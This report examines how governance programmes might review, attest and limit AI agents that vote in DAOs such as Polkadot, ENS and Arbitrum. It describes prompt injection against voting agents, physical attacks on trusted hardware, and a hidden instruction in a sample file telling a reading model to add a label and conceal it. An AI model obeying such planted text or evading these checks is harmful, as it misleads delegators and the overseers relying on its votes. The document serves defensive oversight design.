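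Karim called his system "semi-deterministic" and warned that perfect reproducibility across different hardware was not guaranteed. A checker should therefore rerun a disputed vote about 20 times instead of once. If the agent published a nay and six of the 20 reruns are also nays, the published vote is not suspicious. If all 20 are ayes, the true chance of a nay is probably below 14%, which would justify asking the operator about the vote but wouldn't prove a forgery.

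A rerun is even less useful if the model has changed since the vote, and a hosted model can change while keeping its name. OpenRouter, which Karim planned to use, can also send requests for the same model to different hosting companies. One host may run an open model at full precision while another rounds its weights to save memory. The developer of a closed model may withdraw it. Karim also intended to replace older models with better ones as they appeared.

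A manifest can't prove which model produced an answer. It can record the model's name, the host and the settings, but the name is only what the service reported. A hash of the answer can confirm that its text is unchanged, but can't identify the model that produced it.

Reviewers can at least watch for changes by sending the agent the same 60 old proposals every week and counting how many votes differ from the original ones. If about 3% normally differ, they would expect about two changes each week. If the votes are independent, nine or more would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 weeks, so a count that high almost certainly means that something has changed. This test would miss a model altered to favour one particular account. If the operator runs an open model on rented machines, a better test is to compare the hash of the model file with that of the reviewers' copy, which anyone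 can do and trusted hardware can enforce.

### Trusted hardware

A *trusted execution environment* is a protected area of a processor, designed to stop even the machine's owner from reading or changing its contents. When a program starts there, the processor hashes it and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer has certified. Anyone can compare the hash in this signed statement, called an *attestation*, with the hash of the reviewed version.

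NEAR AI, which is building services for AI agents, announced a toolkit of this kind developed with Phala Network. The toolkit combines an Intel technology that isolates a whole virtual machine with a similar protection for NVIDIA's graphics chips, which do most of a language model's calculations. According to NEAR AI, users get proof that their application is running on genuine hardware with "the correct, unmodified code", without a significant loss of speed. The announcement gives no speed measurements, and NEAR AI is promoting its own service.

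Attestation is much more useful if the voting key is also inside the protected area. The reviewed program creates the key there and includes its public half in the attestation. Only that program can then sign with the key. On Polkadot, the operator would make the key's account a proxy for the agent's main account. If the operator rewrote the instructions, the program's hash would change and it couldn't use the key. This arrangement prevents the operator from signing a vote by hand from the proxy account, whereas Cybergov's trail can only expose such a vote afterwards.

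The operator could still use the main account to appoint a second proxy and vote through that. The blockchain records which account submitted each vote, so a programme can watch for votes that didn't come from the attested account.

Several other things can go wrong:

- The attestation covers what was in memory when the program started. If the program downloads its instructions or its model afterwards, it has to check their hashes itself, and the reviewers have to confirm that it does.
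- The hash is useful only if outsiders can build exactly the same program from the published code. Otherwise they have nothing to compare it with.
- Protected hardware processes a doctored brief as faithfully as an honest one, so the program must fetch the proposal itself over a secure connection.
- An operator can't load a closed model into its own hardware. The attested program can show that it contacted the model company's server and got this answer, but not which model the company ran.

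The machine's owner is a bigger problem. In 2025, several research teams published physical attacks on trusted hardware from the main manufacturers. Someone with physical access to the machine could defeat the protection by attaching fairly cheap equipment to its memory. Some of the attacks recovered attestation keys, which would let an attacker issue a valid-looking attestation for a program that never ran in protected hardware. The manufacturers generally consider physical attacks outside the scope of what these products defend against.

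That may be acceptable when a bank rents a server from a large cloud company, since the bank is the customer and the cloud company has a reputation to lose. With a voting agent, the machine may belong to the person the attestation is meant to restrain. Requiring the agent to run in a large cloud company's data centre helps, but ordinary attestations don't show where a machine is, so the programme needs separate evidence from the cloud company.

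Karim rejected this approach in his application, calling such hardware "opaque" and proposing to rely on "radical transparency" instead. That was sensible for a hobby project because it avoided a lot of engineering work and dependence on a manufacturer's secrets. But an operator can combine the hardware with transparency, since an attested program can publish its inputs, outputs and manifest just as Cybergov did.

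### Proofs of the calculation

A cryptographic *proof of inference* doesn't depend on the machine at all. The operator publishes a hash $c$ of the reviewed model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it behaves. For each vote, the operator then produces a short proof that

$$H(w) = c \quad \text{and} \quad f_w(x) = y,$$

meaning that a model with those weights, given the text $x$, produces the answer $y$. Anyone can check the proof without running the model. They don't have to trust the operator, GitHub or a chip manufacturer, only the mathematics and the software that implements it. The proof also doesn't reveal the weights, so a company with a closed model could provide one if it wanted to.

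The obstacle is the time and memory needed to make the proof. The zkLLM system, published in 2024, needed up to 15 minutes to prove one calculation by a model with 13 billion parameters (weights), and newer systems may well be faster. That would be too slow for a chatbot, but a delegate has days to vote. Three models of that size would take up to 45 minutes. If the time grew in proportion to size, a model 50 times larger would need about half a day, which is still acceptable for a vote, although the prover might run out of memory first. Small models are also the easiest to manipulate, so an operator who picks one because its calculations are easier to prove may end up with a worse delegate.

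These proof systems usually need the model's arithmetic in whole numbers, so the proof applies to a rounded version of the model. Rounding may flip a close vote, as may running the model on a different chip. Reviewers therefore have to test the rounded version.

A proof of inference shows only that the model produced a particular answer from a particular input. Formal verification would show that a program meets its specification whatever the input, for example that it never votes to pay an unknown account, but Xia and colleagues consider this out of reach for such models at present.

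*Fraud proofs* require less computation. The operator publishes a result, which stands unless someone challenges it within a set time. If someone does, the two sides narrow the dispute to a single step of the calculation, and a judge repeats that step. This requires at least one honest person to rerun the calculation before the deadline. The calculation must also be exactly reproducible, because otherwise two honest people could get different results from rounding errors. Most DAOs have decision periods long enough for a challenge, but Polkadot's voting system has no procedure for one, so the programme would have to make the agent wait until the result is final before it votes.

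### Agent registries

Registries address the separate problem of knowing which agent one is dealing with. The best-known standard is ERC-8004, *Trustless Agents*, which a group from MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase proposed in August 2025 (Singh, 2026). It defines three registries, which record who an agent is, what its clients say about it, and whether independent validators have checked its work.

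The third registry is relevant here because it gives validators a place to publish the kinds of evidence described above, although it does not produce any of that evidence itself. The Ethereum specification lets validators rely on rerunning the work with money at stake, on proofs of inference or on trusted hardware. In principle, a reviewer could post the hash of the approved version in the registry, and anyone could compare it with the hash of the version that cast each vote.

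The standard spread quickly while still a draft. The contracts went live on Ethereum's main network on 29 January 2026, according to Giri, who counted about 20,000 registered agents when writing about it. Around the launch, Live Bitcoin News reported that the validation registry was still under technical review and that users couldn't access it. Quicknode still listed the standard as a draft in May. Xia and colleagues found that only two of 13 Ethereum standards aimed directly at AI agents had reached final status, and they note that many of the drafts are already in use. EconoTimes' *Ethereum Repository Adds Two Draft Proposals for AI Agent Standards* reports two more drafts from October 2026, one of which covers how groups of agents make decisions.

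Registration alone is weak evidence about an agent. In early December 2026, ASPERN's *Where anyone was rated* counted about 2.36 million registrations on Ethereum-compatible networks. On 2 December the data provider tried to contact 2,520 of the servers behind registered agents, and 369 (15%) answered successfully. Ratings are just as weak, and a programme that relied on them to admit agents would be easy to fool. Of the 236,855 agents with any rating, 92% had exactly one rater, and ten addresses had written 34% of all ratings.

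An entry can also go out of date without anyone noticing. Only 9% of the registrations store the agent's description on the blockchain. The rest rely on a file stored elsewhere, which the owner can rewrite unless the entry identifies it by its hash. The identity is the same type of token as a digital collectible, so its owner can normally sell it, and a good reputation may pass to the new operator. For an agent on Polkadot, someone would also have to prove that the registered identity and the voting account belong together, for instance by signing a message with both keys.

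### Matching the proof to the power

None of these methods catches everything an operator might do. The table's hardware column assumes that the attested program fetches the proposal itself and holds the voting key.

| What the operator does | Manifest and public run | Trusted hardware | Proof of inference | Registry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrites the instructions | Caught if someone compares versions | Prevented | Caught if the proof covers the instructions | Missed |
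| Swaps the model | Missed if a provider hosts it | Prevented for open models | Caught | Missed |
| Doctors the proposal text | Caught only by reading it | Prevented | Caught only by reading it | Missed |
| Signs a vote by hand | Caught afterwards | Caught, as it comes from another account | Caught, as there is no proof | Missed |
| Runs the reviewed agent, which backs a fraud | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |

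The last row is the same for every method because each establishes only which program ran, not whether it votes well. If the reviewed version of an agent votes for a disguised takeover, a valid proof only rules out tampering. The same is true of a prompt injection, because the attacker's text is part of $x$ and the proof only confirms that the model followed the injected instructions.

Xia and colleagues suggest matching the strength of the proof to the stakes, with weaker guarantees such as reputation or a financial bond for agents that only assist people. For a delegate of Cybergov's size, a public run that includes the fetching step, an automatic check of every vote and a day's wait before signing would probably be enough, and would cost little more than Karim's existing setup. An agent with ten times the voting power justifies keeping the key in trusted hardware at a data centre the operator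 doesn't control. Proofs of inference are worth requiring once they work for the models that do best in the attack and voting tests. Requiring them sooner would favour delegates that use small models.

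## Who reviews and who decides

Running these tests and checking these proofs is a technical job, but deciding whether the results are good enough is political, because approving an agent exposes other people's money to whatever risk remains. The Web3 Foundation selected Cybergov and GoverNoun without publishing a technical verdict, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it had weighed the risks and accepted them or had never assessed them.

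### Six possible reviewers

A foundation or a committee can do the technical work, or the programme can hire an audit firm. It can also hold an *open audit contest*, in which many people search the same system for flaws and share a prize, or offer a *bug bounty*, a standing reward for each valid flaw reported. Another option is to use *staked validators*, reviewers who put down a deposit and lose it if their report proves bad.

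| Reviewer | Independence | Skill | Cost and speed | How someone could capture it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation | Low if it wants its own programme to succeed | Knows the network, may lack AI security staff | Cheap and quick | Pressure from partners and friends |
| Committee | Depends on who appoints it | Mixed | Cheap with volunteers, often slow | Packing the seats |
| Audit firm | Good if the applicant neither picks nor pays it | High for code, less certain for language models | Expensive, usually weeks | Hope of repeat business, or a scope that avoids the weak spots |
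| Open contest | High | Broad but uneven | A fixed prize, then time for judging | Friendly judges, or entrants who keep their best attacks |
| Bug bounty | High | Unpredictable | Payment per flaw, no end date | An operator who dismisses valid reports |
| Staked validators | Depends on who rules on bad reports | Varies | A fee that covers the risk, quick for simple checks | A bribe larger than the expected loss |

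These judgements are general because nobody seems to have tried all six on AI delegates. DAOs' arrangements for other reviews show how much depends on who chooses the reviewer and who pays.

### Choosing and paying an auditor

In *Adding ProposalBond to ENS Governor to make proposing more accessible*, steward.estmcmxci.eth explains that the software company Agora wanted to change the ENS voting contract so that people with less voting power could submit proposals if they put down a bond. The plan called for two audits, with Agora choosing one auditor and the stewards of an ENS working group choosing the other. ENS would pay for both audits, Agora would make the changes the auditors asked for at no extra charge, and the results would be public. The proposal passed, but it records only the plan, not the audits.

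The two choices were less independent than they look. For its own choice, Agora recommended OpenZeppelin, which it was already working with to get its ideas into the firm's standard contracts. Agora also suggested four candidates for the stewards' choice and took responsibility for organising the audits. The firms may all be excellent, but a governance programme that copies this plan should have the second party draw up its own list and have each auditor report directly to the programme.

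A second audit helps most when the two firms use different methods. Firms that rely on the same AI tools tend to miss the same flaws, much as similar models make the same mistakes when they vote.

*Improvements to the Arbitrum Audit Program* (hvax.eth, 2026) describes a $10 million programme that began in August 2025 and subsidises audits from a common fund for projects building on Arbitrum. Its committee consists of the Arbitrum Foundation, Offchain Labs (the company that developed Arbitrum) and a security expert elected by the DAO. If each has one vote, the two organisations can outvote the elected member.

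Subsidised projects had to keep their audited code exclusive to Arbitrum for a fixed period or repay the whole subsidy. Several good applicants withdrew because of this condition, many in the final stage of talks. The April 2026 proposal would let the committee waive exclusivity for projects that commit to Arbitrum in other ways, such as launching new features there first. A programme for AI delegates should not require exclusivity at all. GoverNoun already worked for Nouns DAO on Ethereum, and two communities that use the same agent can share the cost of reviewing it.

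### NEAR's committee and the team that might have checked it

Keeping reviewers' identities secret undermines their authority, as in the case of the Screening Committee of NEAR's House of Stake. *NEAR Governance Watchfrog*, a blog by a community member called Dacha, reported in 2025 that the NEAR Foundation had declined to name two of the committee's members. It also reported a poll in which 60% of respondents thought delegates and token holders could filter out spam proposals without the committee. The blog was campaigning for change and doesn't give the number of voters, and another participant accused Dacha of presenting false claims as facts. Even if the blog is unreliable, the objection to secret members holds, because an applicant can't point out a reviewer's conflict of interest without knowing who the reviewer is.

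In October, *Creation of a Due Diligence Team* (Dacha, 2025) proposed that House of Stake's Security Council appoint three people with no paid role in the organisations they might examine. They would look for hidden financial ties and check the record of anyone seeking money or an appointment. Within seven days they would recommend approval, approval with changes, deferral or rejection, and the council would make the final decision. The pilot was to complete 15 reviews in the first quarter of 2026, with no budget beyond occasional payments for deeper investigations.

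One reply argued that when two bodies share a responsibility, each tends to assume the other has done the work. Another called for an AI agent to do the screening instead. Dacha had hoped for a vote by December 2025, but the document was still marked "Proposal" in January 2026, and there is no sign that House of Stake adopted it.

The team would have checked people, which is useful for vetting an agent's operator, but unpaid volunteers could hardly audit code and run hundreds of attacks in a week. The Security Council would also have appointed the members, approved their pay and been able to remove them, so they would have been badly placed to examine anyone close to the council independently.

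### Contests, bounties and deposits

An open contest is a good way to test attacks on language models, because success may depend on one person's odd idea. In the discussion of Dacha's proposal, a supporter of AI delegates suggested a "capture the delegate" hackathon, in which people would try to break an agent while its developers patched it. This would produce a valuable collection of attacks, but the final agent would differ from the one most people had attacked. The programme would have to freeze the final version and repeat every successful attack on it. It would also need paid judges, since entrants with AI tools can submit hundreds of reports, many of them wrong.

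A bug bounty costs little until someone finds a flaw, but a lack of reports is almost no evidence that an agent is secure, because the programme doesn't know how many people have looked. In the earlier example of a close race for 80,000 DOT, a reliable attack on one agent was worth 5,200 DOT. A reward of 500 DOT might attract researchers who enjoy the work, but it gives a dishonest one no financial reason to report the attack instead of using it. The programme should hold the money and judge the reports itself, because an operator could avoid both payment and embarrassment by rejecting a valid report.

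Deposits are meant to make dishonest reports expensive. Suppose a validator deposits $S$, someone offers a bribe $b$ for a false report, and there is a chance $d$ that the fraud comes to light. The bribe is worth taking if

$$b > d \times S.$$

If one in four false reports is discovered, the deposit must be at least four times the largest plausible bribe. If that bribe is 5,200 DOT, the deposit must be at least 20,800 DOT.

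A bad report is harder to define. A validator might run 300 attacks, report truthfully that none succeeded, and then see attack 301 work. Taking the deposit would punish honest work and encourage validators to fail every agent. Deposits therefore work better for claims that anyone can recheck, such as whether the running version matches the approved hash, than for judgements about how an agent will behave.

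### An admission review for community-built agents

A fuller model comes from outside blockchain governance. The security company Tenable runs the CyberAgents Exchange, a public registry of AI agents and add-ons for security teams, which opened in August 2026 and soon had more than 100 entries. Every submission gets a basic review. Tenable's *Introducing the CyberAgents Exchange AI Inspector* describes a deeper one for selected high-risk submissions, which uses OpenAI's cybersecurity models and was due to start that September. Its main steps are:

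1. The reviewers tie the review to one commit. Any material change to the submission requires a new review.
2. They rate how far they trust the author and any organisation behind the project, using public reputation, earlier open-source work and signs of throwaway accounts. The rating helps them decide whether to continue.
3. A scanner looks for exposed personal data, access to sensitive data and prompt injections. The submission can't move on until someone has resolved whatever the scanner flags.
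4. AI models and people examine the code and the written instructions.
5. The reviewers install the submission in a clean, isolated environment, following only its documented steps, and compare what it does with what its documentation claims.
6. The author must fix serious security failures. The reviewers may accept other findings if there is a written reason and a commitment to follow up.

Two of Tenable's practices are worth copying. First, because the reviewing model may read hostile text, Tenable marks text-only submissions as data before passing them to the model, and runs a separate check for hidden content. In one sample file, the check found an invisible instruction for any model reading the file to add a label to its output and not mention the instruction. Second, if a model refuses to analyse a component, the reviewers don't count the refusal as a pass. They record it and move the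 component to a model with fewer restrictions.

Tenable separates policy from technical review in one case, tools built to attack other systems. It first decides whether the registry should host such a tool, and expects to reject most of them before any technical work begins. A governance programme could likewise avoid unnecessary reviews by first deciding whether it wants agents that execute payments.

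Tenable wants its registry to grow, and many of the entries came from an event it organised, so it is not a neutral judge of them. It describes its goal as "to promote strong submissions, not to operate an opaque rejection gate." A foundation eager to announce its first AI delegates would have the same incentive to approve them.

A governance programme would have to add a lot to the exchange's review. People who find an agent on the exchange can install the reviewed commit themselves, but a voting agent's operator runs the copy that votes, so the programme needs proof of which version is running, including the model. The exchange's review mainly checks whether a submission is safe to use. An agent can be safe to install and still vote for any team that invents an impressive record, and only attack tests and voting tests would reveal this. The check on the author would have to cover financial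 interests as well as reputation, since a respected developer may be about to ask the treasury for a grant.

### What official standards offer

No official standard yet sets a pass mark for reviewers to use when assessing an AI delegate. NIST, the US standards agency, began its main effort, the *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), in February. The initiative supports industry-led technical standards, open protocols for agents, and research into agent security and identity. Its guidelines are voluntary.

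The work is still at an early stage. NIST collected comments on agent security until 9 March 2026, and Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, have since summarised them. On 27 October, Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, published the second post in a NIST series on how agents identify themselves and receive permissions. On 9 November, NIST released a draft catalogue of attacks on AI agents and possible defences, with comments open until 18 December. Reviewers can use the draft to describe attacks in consistent terms, which is its main purpose. NIST is also adapting its general catalogue of security controls to AI systems. (Readers looking for these texts should know that the newer ones say "SI". As Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, explains, a September order told federal agencies to replace "artificial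 intelligence" with "superintelligence".)

The most practical official text is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with the US agencies CISA and NSA and the cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The NSA (2026) announced it on 30 April. It is non-binding advice for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and industry, but much of it fits a DAO. The agencies recommend regular third-party reviews of systems with high privileges, a gradual increase in an agent's autonomy, and cryptographic proof that agents are running the expected, unmodified code. In one of their examples, a purchasing agent has broad access, and its owner checked its permissions only at the start. An attacker who compromises a minor tool uses the agent to approve payments, and the logs look normal.

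Taken literally, the agencies' advice would rule out most AI delegates. They say organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and that a person should approve any high-impact action in advance. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised individuals not to give agents broad decision-making authority. A vote worth under 1% of turnout is arguably low-risk, since other voters usually outweigh it. That argument is hard to make for an agent that moves treasury money on its own judgement. A programme that admits such an agent should explain publicly why it is departing from this advice.

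The agencies also warn that security evaluations for agents can be sensitive to small changes in wording and may only partly reflect real use, which can make reliable validation "nearly impossible". In June, NIST announced a proof, based on the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, that it says supports continuously monitoring and updating AI systems. A programme should therefore treat a good review as evidence about one version of an agent at one time, and decide how much power that evidence justifies giving it.

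### From findings to a decision

Reviewers should report technical results without deciding the political question of how much the community should risk for the benefits. They can report, for example, that attackers obtained an aye on three of 60 bad proposals within 100 attempts each. If they call the agent "safe enough", they are also judging whether the risk is worth taking, and security experts have no special authority over that.

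The programme should write its decision rule before the tests begin, so that it can't lower the bar for an applicant it likes. Some findings should bar admission until the operator has fixed them and the reviewers have retested the agent:

- the agent has a flaw that the code audit rated critical;
- the operator can't show which version is running;
- the operator has hidden a financial interest or refused access to a component the reviewers need;
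- attacks succeed on more proposals than the limit set in advance.

A test that the reviewers couldn't run should count as an open question, not as a pass. If the question is important, the programme should postpone the decision.

For the remaining findings, the programme can compare the expected loss with a limit. If $H_i$ is the harm that flaw $i$ could do, estimated as in the code audit, and $r_i$ is the chance that someone exploits it during the agent's term, the rule is

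$$\sum_i r_i H_i \le L,$$

where $L$ is the largest expected loss the programme will accept.

The earlier flaw could go unnoticed for twenty proposals and cost 10,400 DOT. If the chance of exploitation is 30%, the expected loss is 3,120 DOT, so the agent fails if $L$ is 2,000 DOT. If the programme makes automatic checks of every vote a condition of admission, and the checks would expose the flaw after two proposals, the harm falls to 1,040 DOT and the expected loss to 312 DOT, so the agent passes.

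The estimate of $r_i$, the chance of exploitation, is little better than a guess. In the example, the agent would pass with the condition even if exploitation were certain. Without the condition, it would pass if the chance were 10% and fail if it were 20%, and no reviewer can estimate the chance that precisely. The programme should prefer conditions that keep the decision from depending on this guess.

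The reviewers should estimate $r_i$ and $H_i$, and the programme should set the limit $L$ without changing their estimates. Ideally, the people whose money is at risk should approve $L$. The Web3 Foundation lent its own tokens, which it can do on Polkadot without anyone's permission. But a bad vote would mostly cost the treasury, which belongs to the whole network. A foundation in this position could at least put its limit to a public vote. Under the joint guidance, organisations should define who owns the risk. For an AI delegate, this should mean that a named person or body signs the risk acceptance and answers for it later.

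### What to publish, and when

The public needs enough information to challenge the decision, but some of that information would help an attacker. Timing resolves most of the conflict.

| Information | When to publish it |
|---|---|
| Reviewers' names, who chose and paid them, the scope and the decision rule | Before the tests begin |
| The approved version, attack success rates, accepted risks and who accepted them | At least a week before the agent receives voting power |
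| Details of repaired flaws | Once a retest confirms the repair |
| Attack wordings that still work | After a later version resists them, or after the agent has lost its power |
| Test cases reserved for future reviews | After their last use |

The week's wait gives people time to object while they can still affect the outcome. The ENS plan similarly called for lengthening the delay before voting on ordinary proposals from one block to 24 hours, so that the DAO would have time to protect itself.

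Withholding details could also let the reviewers or the programme quietly soften the report later. To prevent this, the programme can publish a hash of the full report on the day of the decision and the report itself later. The published summary should still describe an unrepaired flaw in general terms, since delegators need to know that it exists.

Whether to publish an agent's instructions is a harder question. In the NEAR discussion, one participant wanted AI delegates whose prompts everyone could inspect, to reduce conflicts of interest. A developer who had tried to build such agents replied that open prompts would let proposers practise on a private copy. In the earlier calculation, such practice made an attack 50 times as valuable, so secrecy does give some protection. But delegators can't check that an agent follows its mandate if they can't read its instructions, and the operator,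 who may be the attacker, knows them anyway. Such secrets also tend to leak. Publishing the instructions is usually better, provided that the attackers in the review had them too and the programme sets the agent's voting power accordingly.

### The cost to small teams

A formal review may shut out people like Karim, who built Cybergov in 10 to 15 hours. Subsidising the auditor's fee isn't enough to prevent this. Arbitrum's programme does so, yet it received quite a few promising applications from teams whose code and documentation weren't ready for an audit. A company with its own security staff would have little trouble preparing for one. If only such companies pass the review, the programme may also become less secure, because a few similar operators are more likely to use the same models and fail together.

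Helping applicants before the review addresses part of this. The April proposal would have Arbitrum's programme offer early-stage teams AI security scans, which would help them prepare for a full audit but not replace it. A governance programme could similarly offer applicants a shared test kit. If the kit costs 10,000 DOT to build and 500 DOT per use, the cost per applicant is 5,500 DOT with two applicants and 1,000 DOT with twenty. Applicants could practise on a public part of the kit, and the reviewers would keep the rest private for the real test.

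The depth of the review can also depend on how much power the delegate has, so that a small delegate needs only a check of its key and server and a run through the kit, and only a large one needs a review by an outside firm. The developer in the NEAR discussion preferred to spend nothing on AI delegates, but did not object to independent developers building them if they earned the community's trust and their own delegations. That route is cheap and open to anyone, but it favours people who can work unpaid for months, and a good voting record is weak evidence of how an agent handles an attack.

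An operator who can't keep a signing key safe shouldn't hold delegated votes, however good the agent's judgement is. The programme can't avoid losing that agent's vote, but the agent could still publish recommendations without a key.

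## Limits on authority, renewed review and removal

Even a good review leaves some risk. If attackers got an aye on three of 60 bad proposals in the tests, a programme that admits the agent has to expect a determined attacker to succeed sometimes. The total damage then depends on how much harm one bad vote can do and how quickly someone can prevent the next.

### What each limit contains

| Limit | Failure it contains | Cost |
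|---|---|---|
| Cap on voting power | Any wrong vote, whatever caused it | The agent can't rescue a close vote either |
| Only certain kinds of proposal | A bad vote on a subject nobody tested | People have to cover the rest |
| Vote-only proxy account | A stolen key, which can vote but can't spend | Very little |
| Wait before voting | Tampering or a misjudgement that someone spots in time | Slow reactions to late changes |
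| Timelock | A bad proposal that has already passed | Good proposals wait too |
| Human decision on major matters | An expensive mistake by the model | Staff time |
| Veto body | A hostile proposal that has won its vote | A few people can block everything |
| Revocable delegation | A series of bad votes | Someone has to keep watch |

A cap helps against every kind of failure, but a programme can't fully enforce one on Polkadot, where anyone can delegate to an account without asking. It can lend less as others lend more:

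$$\text{loan} = \max(0,\ \text{cap} - \text{power lent by others}).$$

If the cap is 200,000 DOT and supporters delegate 150,000, the programme would lend 50,000. If supporters alone exceed the cap, the programme can only withdraw its endorsement. A rival could also abuse the formula by delegating 200,000 votes to the agent, waiting for the programme to withdraw its loan, and then taking the votes back just before an important referendum closes. Adjusting the loan once a month makes this harder, but can leave the agent over its cap for weeks.

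Another option is to divide the power among several providers. A developer who hoped to supply some of the agents suggested that Arbitrum do this with its delegation, in the discussion of Event Horizon's *Agentic Governance Initiative [AGI]*. A dishonest operator or a thief would then control only one share. This protects much less against a misleading proposal that fools similar models.

On Polkadot, the lender can restrict an agent to certain kinds of proposal by delegating only on the matching tracks. An Arbitrum delegation covers every vote, so any restriction there depends on the operator keeping its promise. According to a delegate in *Agentic Governance Initiative [AGI]*, Event Horizon chose to stay out of elections after a dispute over its part in one. When an election didn't appear on Event Horizon's site, another delegate asked whether it had decided to keep its pool out, what criteria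 it had used, and which other votes the pool had skipped. The programme should itself list the votes an agent will stay out of, so that nobody has to ask the operator.

The blockchain can enforce a waiting period too. A Polkadot account can set a delay on its proxy, which must then announce each action and wait before carrying it out. During the wait, the holder of the main account can cancel the action. A thief with the proxy key therefore can't vote at once, and the holder can block the vote if they can get to the main key quickly enough. The delay doesn't restrain the operator, who holds both keys.

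Rules that send major decisions to a person need protection against teams that split a large request into smaller ones. If the agent decides alone on requests up to 50,000 DOT, a team that wants 80,000 can ask for 40,000 twice. The programme can add up each team's requests over six months, but a team could still avoid the limit by applying under two names. The person may also stop reading the agent's recommendations after agreeing with the first hundred. The programme can check for this by inserting a recommendation it knows to be bad about once a month.

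### The ENS Security Council

A veto body catches what the other limits miss, and ENS has one of the best-documented examples. Its timelock holds an approved proposal for two days. alextnetto.eth, in *[EP5.7] [Social] Security Council*, pointed out that the DAO's own voting contract could cancel a proposal, but only through the same voting process that had approved the malicious one. An attacker who had just won the first vote could probably win the second.

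ENS therefore set up a council of eight, any four of whom could cancel a proposal during those two days. The right to cancel normally comes with the right to add proposals to the queue, so the designers had the council act through a small contract that can only cancel proposals. The council was to act only in emergencies, for example when a proposal went against the ENS constitution or benefited only an attacker.

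The main danger was that someone might take over the council. Whoever controlled it could cancel every proposal, including one to abolish it. The contract therefore included a function that anyone could call after two years to permanently remove the council's power.

The ENS security council's power ends automatically unless it is renewed. In mid-2026, according to The Defiant's *ENS Community Member Proposes Dissolving DAO After Founder Blocks Security Council Renewal*, ENS co-founder Nick Johnson single-handedly blocked the renewal. About two weeks earlier, he had delegated close to half of the active voting supply to himself. The old council's power was due to lapse on 24 July, and ENS (2026) announced only on 20 July that the DAO had approved a new council.

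The Defiant's *ENS DAO Votes to Seat New Security Council* reports that Johnson is one of the eight new members and that a veto now takes five signatures. The threshold was previously four, so an attacker must now compromise five members instead of four to block everything, but the council stops working if four members are unreachable, rather than five. ENS also required the elected candidates to pass identity and background checks.

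A council like this would help if one cleverly worded proposal fooled five AI delegates at once and passed. But a DAO that relies on its veto body to catch an agent's mistakes would rarely prevent ordinary losses. Eight people are unlikely to convene over a grant to a team that exaggerated its record, and such a grant doesn't clearly meet the council's criteria.

### Recusal and referenda 1754 and 1755

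An agent may also have to keep out of particular votes because of a conflict of interest. On 15 September 2025, two weeks into the cohort that included Cybergov and GoverNoun, Clawbird submitted two Polkadot referenda on this subject, both on the Wish For Change track, which records what voters want without changing any code.

Referendum 1754, *AI Delegate Conflict of Interest Detection Protocol*, covered any delegate "using AI assistance". Such a delegate should consider recusal from votes on:

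- the oversight of AI in governance;
- the delegation practices of whoever lent it power;
- its own funding or status;
- systems for detecting conflicts of interest.

Delegates would have to announce any transfer of their voting power before the vote, and name every person, organisation or AI involved in the decision. If people and AI shared the decision, delegates would also have to quantify each participant's contribution. A delegate that ignored the recusal rules could have its delegation reviewed.

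Clawbird's summary called the recusal requirements mandatory, but the actual rule was only that delegates "consider" recusal. In a stricter version, *[WFC] Conflict of Interest Detection Protocol for Algorithmic Delegates*, delegates "must recuse themselves".

Referendum 1755, Clawbird's *Governance Integrity Framework for Delegated Systems* (2025), applied to human delegates and DAOs as well as AI delegates. All delegates would have to document their sources, any lobbying, and changes in how they decide. AI delegates would also have to disclose whether a person could override them, under what conditions, and each time this had happened. Algorithmic delegates would need independent oversight, decision logs, regular conflict-of-interest audits and an automatic trigger for recusal. Clawbird compared these requirements to the rule that a contractor must disclose its subcontractors.

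Voters rejected 1754 but never decided on 1755, the broader of the two. Polkassembly lists 1755 as "Timed Out", which on Polkadot means that it never reached its decision period, usually because nobody paid the deposit.

Besides pointing to Cybergov's standards, Le Nexus argued that 1754 would bring bureaucracy that Polkadot didn't need. On 1755, it said it didn't understand the proposal's value and Clawbird should have explained how it differed from 1754. These are fair complaints. The phrase "using AI assistance" would cover a human delegate who asks a chatbot to summarise a proposal. Nobody knows how to calculate what percentage of a decision a model contributed, so the required figures would have been invented.

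The appeal to Cybergov's standards is weaker. Karim chose them himself and could drop them at any time, and they didn't bind any other operator. Le Nexus's comment also identifies him as from Parity, which develops much of Polkadot's software. If so, people would want to know about that connection when Cybergov voted on a proposal that affected Parity. The Web3 Foundation's call advised applicants to abstain from votes on funding for themselves or a competitor, which doesn't obviously cover funding for an employer.

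The record of human overrides was the best idea in either text. Keeping it takes an operator almost no effort, and a delegator who sees 15 overrides in 100 votes learns a lot about who is deciding. The foundation could have made this record and a short list of recusals a condition for lending its own tokens, without asking anyone. That would have avoided most of the bureaucracy, because the rules would have applied only to delegates who wanted the loan.

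Under Entropy's *Updating the Code of Conduct & DAO’s Procedures*, which Arbitrum passed in July 2025, people with a conflict of interest should disclose it on the forum before voting, but they may then vote as they like. Anyone who repeatedly fails to disclose can lose a paid role. The same proposal dropped a rule that limited how election candidates could vote for themselves, because a candidate could get around it by sending money to a new account and buying votes through a vote-selling service. An operator could get around a recusal rule for agents in a similar way, by keeping the agent out of a vote and voting from an account that nobody connects with it.

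Ordinary software can handle simple conflicts of interest by comparing the recipient of a payment with a list of the operator's accounts, employers and business partners. The programme should also specify what recusal means. Where abstentions count towards the quorum, an agent that abstains on its operator's funding request still helps the request pass, so the agent should not cast any vote, including an abstention.

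### When to review again

Approval applies to one version of an agent, and operators change their agents often. If a programme required a full review for every change, it would soon have to stop enforcing that requirement. For example, if a full review takes six weeks and the operator wants a new model every three months, the agent would be under review for nearly half the year.

Strict rules on renewed review can make an agent less secure. Newer models often resist attacks better, as the injection tests on Gemini showed, so an operator who puts off an upgrade to avoid a review may keep a weaker model running. The response to a change should depend on what that change could break.

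| Change | What it calls for |
|---|---|
| New operator, or a new person with access to the keys | Full review and new keys |
| New mandate, such as a different purpose, more tracks or a higher cap | A new decision by the programme, then a full review |
| New tool that can sign, pay or run code | Full review |
| Any other new tool, or a new data source | Audit of the new code, and attack tests through the new route |
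| New version of the same model | Short retest |
| Model from a different developer | Complete attack and voting tests, but no new code audit |
| Reworded instructions | Short retest, or complete voting tests if the criteria for a good proposal change |

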